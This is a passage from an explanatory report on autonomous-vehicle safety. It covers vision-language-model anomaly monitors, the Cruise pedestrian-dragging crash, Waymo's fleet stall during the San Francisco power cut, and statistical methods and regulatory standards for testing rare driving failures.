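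An alarm with a 0.25 per cent chance of being real therefore justifies a stop on the quiet street but only a lower speed on the freeway. If engineers improve the driving software until dangerous situations arise once in 10,000 hours, the same alarm is real only 0.025 per cent of the time, and the car should only slow down on both roads. The monitor therefore has to improve along with the driving software, or its alarms will no longer justify stopping.

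### Language models as monitors

Scores for unfamiliar pixels help little when every object is familiar but the combination is odd, such as traffic lights being carried on a truck. Researchers call these combinations semantic anomalies. *AutoAgent0* used a language model to get a simulated car out of trouble, and other teams want to use such models to detect the trouble in the first place. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) proposes this kind of detection as a safeguard during real driving.

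*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision-language model could run fast enough on a car. Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per image. A compressed version took about half a second. The team considers this acceptable because semantic anomalies usually develop over seconds and the monitor sits outside the main control loop.

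Accuracy was a bigger problem. In a test on photographs of damaged and undamaged roads, a version with a different compression method was right in 83 per cent of its alarms but caught only 47 per cent of the anomalies. On video, the same compression method cut the share caught to 10.6 per cent. The photographs were also a poor test of recognising unfamiliar roads, because the damaged and undamaged roads came from different collections and cameras. A conventional detector separated them almost perfectly, which the team attributes to those differences. The pneumonia network had relied on the same kind of shortcut.

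*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, describes a newer and more useful design that checks whether the car did what the scene required. The model is given a video that stops before the outcome and predicts the right action. Software then compares that prediction with the car's actual movement. A monitor like this could in principle flag a car that drives past a stopped school bus, a scene that an unfamiliarity score might rate as ordinary.

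On 235 generated clips, the two-step method caught 77.3 per cent of the wrong actions and passed 88.0 per cent of the right ones. Asking the model for a verdict in a single step caught 53.6 per cent and passed 92.8 per cent. These percentages imply about 110 wrong actions and 125 right ones, so the two-step method caught 26 more wrong actions but also raised six more false alarms.

That is a good trade-off in a test where nearly half the clips show a mistake. On the road, a monitor that checked one clip every five seconds and wrongly flagged 12 per cent would raise 86 false alarms an hour. Cutting that to one every three hours would mean wrongly flagging only one clip in 2,160. The real gap is probably smaller, because the test used deliberately unusual scenes and most driving is routine. But the method also checks movements the car has already made. To prevent a mistake, it would have to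 check the planned path early enough for the car to change it. For now, such monitors look more useful for finding mistakes in recorded drives than for deciding when a car should stop.

### When pulling over was the danger

Even a correct decision to fall back can end badly if the car chooses the wrong manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal in front of a Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane. A human-driven car hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

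Cruise (2024) released two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. The system worked as built but relied on two wrong inputs. The first was the position of the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used by the collision software detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The system was designed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

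The car was already in that lane, which should have been enough for it to stop there, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software searched for another place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, causing a mismatch in wheel speeds. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 30 metres.

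The fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. It also treated a doubtful estimate of her position as certain. On the figures used above, if dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as waiting in the lane, the car should stay where it is unless the chance of a person underneath is below 0.1 per cent. The car had just hit something that its rules treated as a person, and had then lost track of it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving. Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

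The first impact is more disputed. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the woman landed in its lane, but it started only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. Koopman objects that the danger was visible earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the robotaxi predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but its software considered only collisions involving the robotaxi. Slowing down at that point would have had very little downside.

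Cruise made matters worse for itself in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. Its staff had known about the dragging since the morning after the crash, but they played or tried to play a video without pointing it out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company later gave up robotaxis.

Its successors still have to choose between moving and staying put. In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that its system is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. Waymo didn't describe a check for someone under the car in the letter, although it may well have one.

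### A whole fleet confused at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Traffic signals that have gone dark are not unusual. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. During a large outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that they backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked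 in smaller outages. It eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

A rough model shows why a system with plenty of spare capacity can fail this way. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so about eight assistants are busy on average. If the requests are independent, a staff of 20 is overloaded only about 0.02 per cent of the time.

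Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask every five minutes. The 20 assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, but 1,000 moving cars send 200. If cars stand still while they wait, the queue grows until about 800 of them are stationary, each for around 20 minutes. Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 standing. Keeping up would take more than 90 assistants, over ten times the normal workload. (Real cars often resolve the question before anyone answers, so this overstates the problem.)

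This is correlated novelty, in which many cars meet the same unfamiliar situation together. It also makes stopping more disruptive, because hundreds of waiting cars can block fire engines and one another, where a single car at an intersection would only be a nuisance. A threshold that is sensible for one car can therefore be badly wrong for a fleet. Human drivers get confused too, but they don't all respond in the same way. Interviewed by Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman calls the shared response of a fleet a common cause failure. He notes that even if 98 per cent of 1,000 robotaxis handled an emergency correctly, 20 would still be stuck.

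Extra staff can't help if the connection fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so we don't know how many cars were waiting in a queue and how many couldn't reach anyone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests two other possible causes: software that handles queues badly, and cars that reject every path an assistant proposes. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

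Smith also wants the industry to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to handle its own failures.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. This addresses the cause of the queue, and the same information serves the whole fleet. But it also removes some human checks, and it covers a kind of emergency that has already happened. An earthquake could cause dark signals, rubble and lost connections at once.

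### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They were more open about where the assistants work, and most gave some figure for the one-way communication delay between car and assistant.

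| Company | Location of assistants | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Withheld |
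| Tesla | Texas and California | Withheld |

Markey's report emphasises these delays, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delays matter most for Tesla, whose staff can steer a car directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort. The other companies say their assistants only advise. For a stationary car waiting for advice, a quarter of a second is tiny compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene, or the time spent in a long queue.

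The report also criticises Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Whether assistants know the local rules is a fair concern, but the report's main example of bad advice, the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, came from an assistant in Michigan. That example is stronger evidence against the companies' claim that their cars would ignore unsafe advice.

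Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In its letter to Markey, the company says that assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. It plans staffing from forecasts by city and time of day, which suits ordinary demand but not a sudden power cut. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis. This is a sensible way to stop a queue from growing, provided the cars already on the road can get out of the way.

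Waymo considers the number of requests for remote help a trade secret and says it is not material to judging how well the system drives. That may be right for an ordinary day, when a car that often requests help may simply be cautious. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. But it didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show how much less help the cars need.

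To judge whether remote assistants could cope in an emergency, we need to know how many requests cars send them. If each request took 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each of its 3,000 cars. Outsiders can't tell how close normal demand comes to that limit, or how much it would rise in an earthquake. Koopman proposes a full-scale drill in San Francisco, modelled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. A drill could measure how long cars wait for help and how many block the road, even if companies didn't publish their request rates.

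## How to measure accuracy on rare cases

A citywide drill would test how a whole fleet copes with one emergency, but most rare situations involve a single car. Testers can measure how often a car handles these situations wrongly if they collect enough suitable cases. The statistics are fairly simple, but they require far more cases than most people expect.

### A test in six steps

Take freeway lane closures, which Waymo's cars have driven into several times. A test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) handles them could run like this:

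1. State the circumstance and define failure. Here, a car running one named version of the software, with no human driver, approaches an active lane closure on a freeway. It fails if any wheel crosses the line of cones, whether or not it hits anything.
2. Divide the circumstance into contexts before seeing any results. Day or night, mapped or unmapped, and with or without workers on foot would give eight.
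3. Set the failure rate that matters. A fleet that drives four million miles a week and meets a closure every 10,000 miles has 400 encounters a week. If it fails once in 1,000, a car enters roadworks about every two and a half weeks, which may well be too often.
4. Gather cases that played no part in training. Holding back some clips of a closure isn't enough if the training data includes other clips of the same one.
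5. Measure each context separately, counting the encounters as well as the failures.
6. Report the uncertainty. "No failures" means little without the number of encounters behind it.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

If a car fails in a share p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many clean encounters would be convincing, testers usually set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for n:

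n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a system handles n encounters without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If a car meets one closure every 10,000 miles, the test would take 30 million miles. If the closures were split evenly among eight contexts, showing the same rate separately in each would take 240 million miles.

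The 3/n shortcut is too rough for very small tests, but the full formula still works. The Toyota Camry avoided AAA's dummy in all five night runs, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 45 per cent.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good cars. A car that fails on average once in 3,000 encounters, three times better than required, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good cars without lowering the standard.

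| Failures allowed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a car failing 1 in 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 86% |

Testers have to choose a row before the test starts. If they plan for no failures but see one and extend the test to 4,740 encounters, a car with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

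The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, and encounters at the same site are not. Suppose the 3,000 come from 300 sites with ten cars passing each. A common correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of encounters per site, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes at one site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 550 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.55 per cent. Adding more roadworks sites therefore lowers the bound much more than adding encounters at the same sites.

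### RAND's mileage figures

Deaths are the rarest of these outcomes, so measuring their rate takes the most miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. From these it calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three kinds of claim with 95 per cent confidence.

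| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

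A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish the cars' safety by test driving before release. Their figures are minimums because they treated the human rates as known exactly. In fact, many injuries go unreported and the death rate changes over time.

Fleets have since grown, and one that drives four million miles a week would cover the 161 million miles needed for injuries in about 40 weeks, though 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. A larger improvement also takes far fewer miles to prove than a 20 per cent one. Two or fewer deaths in about 580 million miles would show that driverless cars were safer than human drivers, and cars with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87 per cent chance of achieving this. But a company gathers this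 many miles by carrying passengers, so it has to release the cars before it has the evidence that was supposed to justify releasing them.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles without an accident. Anyone building a car would take precautions, which give some confidence in it before it drives at all. Suppose earlier tests make engineers 90 per cent sure that their car fails at closures once in 10,000 encounters rather than once in 500. After 1,000 encounters without a failure, they should be 98 per cent sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50 per cent, they would reach only 87 per cent. Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but the conclusion then depends on how good that evidence was, and the researcher accepts that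 strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can also learn more from each case by running it twice and changing one thing between runs, as Fail2Drive does with its paired routes. The conditions the two runs share affect both equally, so much of the random variation cancels out when testers compare the results.

For example, a car might succeed on 63 of 100 familiar routes and on 48 of the 100 unfamiliar routes paired with them. If it succeeded only on the familiar route in 18 pairs and only on the unfamiliar one in 3, the drop of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. With two unrelated sets of 100 routes, the margin would be almost 14 points, and matching the paired test's precision would take more than twice as many routes.

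The result measures how sensitive the car is to a change the tester chose, which is easy to mistake for its failure rate on the road. A car that fails whenever a pig replaces a pedestrian has a serious weakness, but how often it will crash also depends on how often it meets pigs. Pairs can also mislead if the swap changes more than the tester intended. A pig is shorter than a pedestrian as well as less familiar, so the car may have missed it because of its height.

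### Scenario catalogues

Developers often test from a catalogue of situations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes how they narrow a general description, such as "a car cuts in", to ranges of speed, distance and weather, and then to exact values they can run. Ten features with five possible values each already give almost ten million scenarios, so nobody can run them all.

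A team that has ticked off every situation in the catalogue still knows little about the remaining risk, because the catalogue doesn't record how often each situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of such faults could leave safety almost unchanged.

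Either catalogues or random driving can be the better test. Suppose testers can do 10,000 runs and the software has two faults. It fails half the time at flooded underpasses, which make up one in 10,000 real situations, and once in 1,000 times at merges, which make up one in five.

| Method | Chance of finding the underpass fault | Chance of finding the merging fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 situations drawn at random from real driving | 39% | 86% |
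| 100 runs in each of 100 catalogue entries | Almost 100% | 10% |

The catalogue almost always finds the underpass fault but usually misses the merging fault, which would cause four times as many failures on the road. A sensible tester would use both methods.

To get an overall failure rate from a catalogue, testers have to weight each entry by its share of real driving. The runs within each entry also have to vary as those situations do on the road. If the catalogue's merges are all unusually tight, the estimated failure rate will be too high even if the shares are accurate.

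### Searching for failures

Search software looks directly for dangerous scenarios. It might start with a car cutting in ahead, move that car a little closer or make it brake a little harder, and keep the changes that bring the tested car nearer to a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios derived from crashes. It also notes that two common ways to save computing time, replacing the full simulation with a quick approximation and testing one module at a time, often make tests less realistic and miss how the whole system behaves.

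Because a search deliberately looks for crashes, 300 crashes in 1,000 runs does not mean that the car's crash rate is 30 per cent. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver. A search that finds no crashes is even harder to interpret, because the car could be safe or the search could have missed its faults. Testers can check the search by planting known faults and counting how many it finds.

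### Speeding up the rare events

Importance sampling keeps much of the speed of a search and still produces a failure rate. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are on the road, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of the weights of the failed runs

weight = (how often the event occurs on the road) ÷ (how often it occurs in the test)

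Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 real encounters but in half of the test runs. Each failure at a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If the car fails 50 times in 10,000 runs, always at cut-ins, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one failure per million encounters. Ordinary testing would need about 50 million runs to produce 50 failures.

The method can go badly wrong when the car fails where nobody expected it to. An ordinary encounter in this test has a weight of about 2, so a single failure in one would add 2 ÷ 10,000 to the estimate of one in a million and make it about 200 times as large. With no failures in 5,000 ordinary runs, the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 0.06 per cent, or 600 in a million. The estimate is therefore believable only if other evidence shows that the car is extremely reliable in ordinary encounters.

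Feng and colleagues published the best-known driving version in *Nature* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), they drove a real test car on two closed tracks among virtual cars that had learned dangerous manoeuvres from traffic data. The team had removed from that data the long stretches in which nothing dangerous happens. The university reports that this reduced the miles needed by 99.99 per cent, and the cost and time by a factor of 1,000.

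A cut of 99.99 per cent would reduce 30 million miles to 3,000, but only for dangers that the virtual cars can produce, such as running a red light or cutting in. They can't produce a badly marked lane closure. *TeraSim* (2025) uses a similar approach to look for unforeseen failures in simulation. It starts from a statistical model of natural traffic and increases the number of crashes per mile while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased. That estimate is unbiased only for the modelled traffic, so it leaves out any dangerous behaviour the model doesn't include.

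### Replaying crashes and counting near misses

Engineers can use real crashes as test cases. They can rebuild a crash in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with their own software and see whether the car still crashes, much as Uber did after the death in Tempe. The replay becomes less realistic as soon as the software does something different from the original driver. If the software brakes two seconds earlier, the other driver might have reacted in real life, but in a fixed recording the other car still follows its original path.

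*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a more flexible method called CrashSim. It finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide simulated road users, who can respond to the tested car. This should produce more believable crashes than a search that can make other drivers do anything.

Both approaches begin with crashes that have already happened, mostly to human drivers. A driverless car may avoid all of these crashes because it never gets drunk or looks at a phone, but it may still drive into wet concrete. Testers also need ordinary trips that ended safely, so that they can count the crashes new software would cause as well as those it would prevent.

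Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they give an estimate sooner. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that high-risk near misses can make up for the shortage of crash data. The usual difficulty is that the estimate is only reliable if near misses and crashes rise and fall together. Even if one near miss in 100 ends in a crash with a human driver, the ratio may be different for an ADS. Software that brakes late but precisely could have many near misses and few crashes, while an ADS that fails to detect a chain across the road may hit one without having had any near misses first.

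### Checking a simulator against the road

Most of these methods depend on a simulator, so testers need to know whether its results match those on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 encounters on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated encounters (2.25 per cent). The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83 per cent.

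Running more simulations helps a little, raising the confidence to 91 per cent with 102 near misses in 4,000 runs. The engineers then improve the simulator, and it passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 per cent. They run it 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.69 to 2.98.

That last interval, though narrow, applies only to the simulator. The 500 road encounters still leave a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.0 per cent for the real rate, and more simulation cannot narrow it unless the testers have independent reasons to trust the simulator. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also more than half of the rate. If a failure should happen less than once in 1,000 encounters, a simulator that never produced it would pass easily. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They recommend combining the comparison with evidence about how well the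 simulator models physics, and note that relative error often matters more in safety work.

Engineers who adjust a simulator until it agrees with 500 road encounters have in effect trained it on them, so they need new road data to check the result. They should also compare individual cases as well as totals. A simulator could match the overall rate while producing too many failures in rain and too few at roadworks, which would mislead anyone testing the car at roadworks. If the car has 17 near misses on the road, the testers can rebuild those 17 encounters and count how many go wrong in simulation. A danger that the simulator fails to reproduce is usually worse than a false alarm, because testers may not notice it until the car is on the road.

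### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All of these tests need somebody to name the circumstance first. A way to estimate how much remains unnamed goes back to the Second World War, when, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar problem while working on the German Enigma ciphers. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

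If a fleet has logged 20,000 unusual encounters, and 40 kinds of encounter came up exactly once, the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 20,000, or 0.2 per cent. To see why, we can imagine that a randomly chosen encounter came last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other encounter was of the same kind, and that is true of 40 of the 20,000.

If 15 other kinds came up exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95 per cent range of about 0.12 to 0.28 per cent. The same reasoning puts the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen only once at 2 × 15 ÷ 20,000, or 0.15 per cent. Such kinds matter because one example is rarely enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on the idea to estimate how much of a system's future use will fall in conditions that its data covers too thinly or not at all.

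*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) sets out the standard version of the estimate, which treats the events as a random sample from a single distribution. The next event has to come from that distribution too, so data from a summer in Phoenix gives no estimate for a winter in Boston. Clustered events also distort the result. If 30 cars meet the same street parade, the parade counts as a kind of event seen 30 times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low.

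How events are sorted into kinds also matters. If "animal on the road" is one kind, a fleet will soon stop finding new kinds, but if every species counts separately, it may keep finding them for years. The categories should therefore be fixed in advance, based on whether the car would need to respond differently. Finally, the log has to contain the surprises. Koopman, in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), recommends tracking how often surprises arrive, provided the company is really looking for them.

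Within these limits, the estimate can help test Koopman's argument about heavy tails. The earlier formula for surprises per mile required the frequency of every kind of situation, which nobody knows. Good-Turing estimates the same quantity from a log, and a company could publish it after every million miles. A quick fall in the estimate would be good evidence for the optimists, while a levelling off would support Koopman.

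Software testers have long faced the same question. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats program behaviours as undiscovered species, partly to assess the risk that a security flaw remains after a long search has found none. Testers who keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it looks good are more likely to end up with one that is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks.

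Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the tester wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. An imaginary gambler bets on each test that no new kind will appear. With one possible size of bet, the gambler's money grows by 5 per cent when the bet wins and falls by 45 per cent when it loses. If the true chance is exactly 10 per cent, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of multiplying the starting money by 20. If that happens, the tester can stop and conclude that the true chance has fallen below 10 per cent. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting points, so a run of new kinds of failure in the early tests doesn't ruin the result.

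Li and colleagues tested the method on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, programs that write software, with failures sorted into 538 categories. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. When an imperfect automatic judge did most of the labelling, it needed fewer careful labels (896) but more sessions (8,943). A driverless car would need a threshold far below 10 per cent, which would require many more cases.

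The method also allows testers to include more of some conditions, such as night driving, than the car will meet in use, as long as they know exactly how the two mixes differ and correct for it. A company entering a new city usually doesn't know how they differ. The guarantee also requires that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises during the test. This is true for a fixed system in an unchanging world, but a software update can introduce a kind of failure the old version never had.

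### Testing again after every update

Three thousand clean encounters are evidence only about the software version that was driving. An update can change what a car does in rare conditions, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. A fleet that meets 400 closures a week needs seven and a half weeks to reach 3,000, and its maker may change the software again before then.

Engineers therefore keep a library of old cases and run every new version on all of them, which is called regression testing. The total score is less useful than the individual results because it can hide new faults. If the old version fails on 20 of 10,000 cases and the new one fails on 15, but the old version handled 12 of those 15 correctly, the update has fixed 17 faults and introduced 12. Engineers should investigate each of the 12 before release and run the whole library again after any repair. Koopman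 suspects that faulty behavior in end-to-end networks is particularly hard to remove, because engineers can't easily tell which training data would change it.

The library is a poor guide to how the car will handle new situations, because engineers have already repaired the software until it passed. To measure that, they need a second, sealed set of cases, which becomes less reliable with use. Training on the sealed set spoils it, and even using it to choose between versions does some damage. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on separate sets of 100 cases, and every version's true accuracy is 80 per cent. By luck alone, the best score will be about 87 per cent on average. If the company reports that score, it overstates the accuracy by about 7 points, even though it never trained on the test cases.

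A good score becomes less informative as developers learn what the test contains, and published tests are especially exposed because anyone can study them. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on Fail2Drive's routes, scenarios and objects but allow models already trained on huge general collections of images and text, since nobody could realistically trace everything in those. The rule depends on developers being honest. Testers can make scores stay informative for longer by keeping some cases secret, limiting how often a company can submit a system and replacing cases regularly. A company can do the same internally by having one team write the secret tests and another build the software.

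### Watching the fleet

Even a well-planned test describes the roads as they were when the testers collected the cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks keep changing the mix of situations, and suggest repeating the comparison between simulator and road as data from the fleet arrives. Monitoring can also catch a bad update quickly. If an update raised the failure rate at closures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a fleet with 400 encounters a week would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first week, assuming the encounters were independent. Installing updates on a small part of the fleet first would put fewer people at risk, although the warning would take longer to arrive.

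For this to work, the company has to log every closure its cars meet, including the ones they handle well. Otherwise it can't calculate a rate, or tell whether a month with few failures was due to better software or fewer roadworks. It also needs a way to find failures the software didn't register. A car that drives into roadworks because it failed to recognise them will probably log an uneventful trip. Passenger complaints, reports from road crews and human review of randomly chosen recordings can reveal such cases. Austin's bus cameras can do the same for failures around school buses.

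## What regulators, safety assessors and courts ask for

Companies run most of these tests on their own cars, so other people have to decide whether the results support the companies' claims. Safety assessors check the companies' reasoning, ideally before the cars carry passengers. Regulators decide whether the cars may use the roads, and courts usually become involved only after a crash.

### What safety assessors look for

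Traditional standards for the safety of car electronics deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug. But a car can be dangerous without any fault. When Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Exponent concluded that its system had worked as built. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with dangers like this. It calls the cause a "functional insufficiency", which means either that the engineers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out, or that the system can't perform well enough, for example because its cameras can't see far in fog.

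The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. The towed pickup in Phoenix was presumably unknown and unsafe until two Waymo cars hit it. It then became known and unsafe, and a successful fix would have made it known and safe. The fourth group, unknown and safe, contains situations nobody has considered but the car would handle safely.

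Under ISO 21448, the developer has to address known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or restricting the operational design domain (ODD), then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to search for unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers do this by studying the weaknesses of the sensors and algorithms, running varied simulations, driving on public roads and monitoring the system after release. However, the standard doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk or define when the search is complete. An assessor could reasonably ask for a Good-Turing estimate of how often new kinds of situation still turn up, along with proof that the company was logging them.

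Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For example, a claim that a car is safe around roadworks might rest on smaller claims that it recognises closures, plans a path around them and stops when its confidence is low. Each of these needs its own evidence. The standard includes long lists of hazards to consider, so that companies don't overlook ones such as workers on foot.

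The safety case also has to address surprises, and the company has to track measurements that would show if a claim is false. Suppose a company claims its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 road closures. If seven cars then drive into roadworks on one day, as Waymo's did in May 2026, the company should re-examine the claim and every conclusion that depends on it.

Under UL 4600, an independent assessor judges whether the safety argument is sound and the evidence sufficient. The standard prescribes no particular road test, mileage or pass mark. This flexibility is useful because nobody can write a test for every surprise, but it also makes it easier to pass off a poor argument as a good one. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly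 because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A robotaxi company could easily make a similar mistake by assuming that an excellent overall crash record means its cars are safe around roadworks.

### Approval before launch or recall after failure

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but none yet tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company whose cars have ordinary controls can therefore launch a robotaxi service without federal approval, although some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. This approach lets companies introduce improvements quickly, but the agency often learns of a weakness only after cars have failed on public roads. A recall doesn't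 guarantee that the problem is fixed, as shown by NHTSA's new inquiry into Waymo's repair for how its cars behave around school buses.

Cars without ordinary controls need an exemption from some standards, which gives NHTSA more power before launch. On 30 July 2026, it exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from parts of eight standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). The exemption comes with an "operational authorization", which lets NHTSA set operating conditions and change them later, so the regulator is in effect approving part of the ODD. NHTSA has this power over Zoox because the vehicle lacks mirrors and pedals, which is odd because the quality of the driving matters far more.

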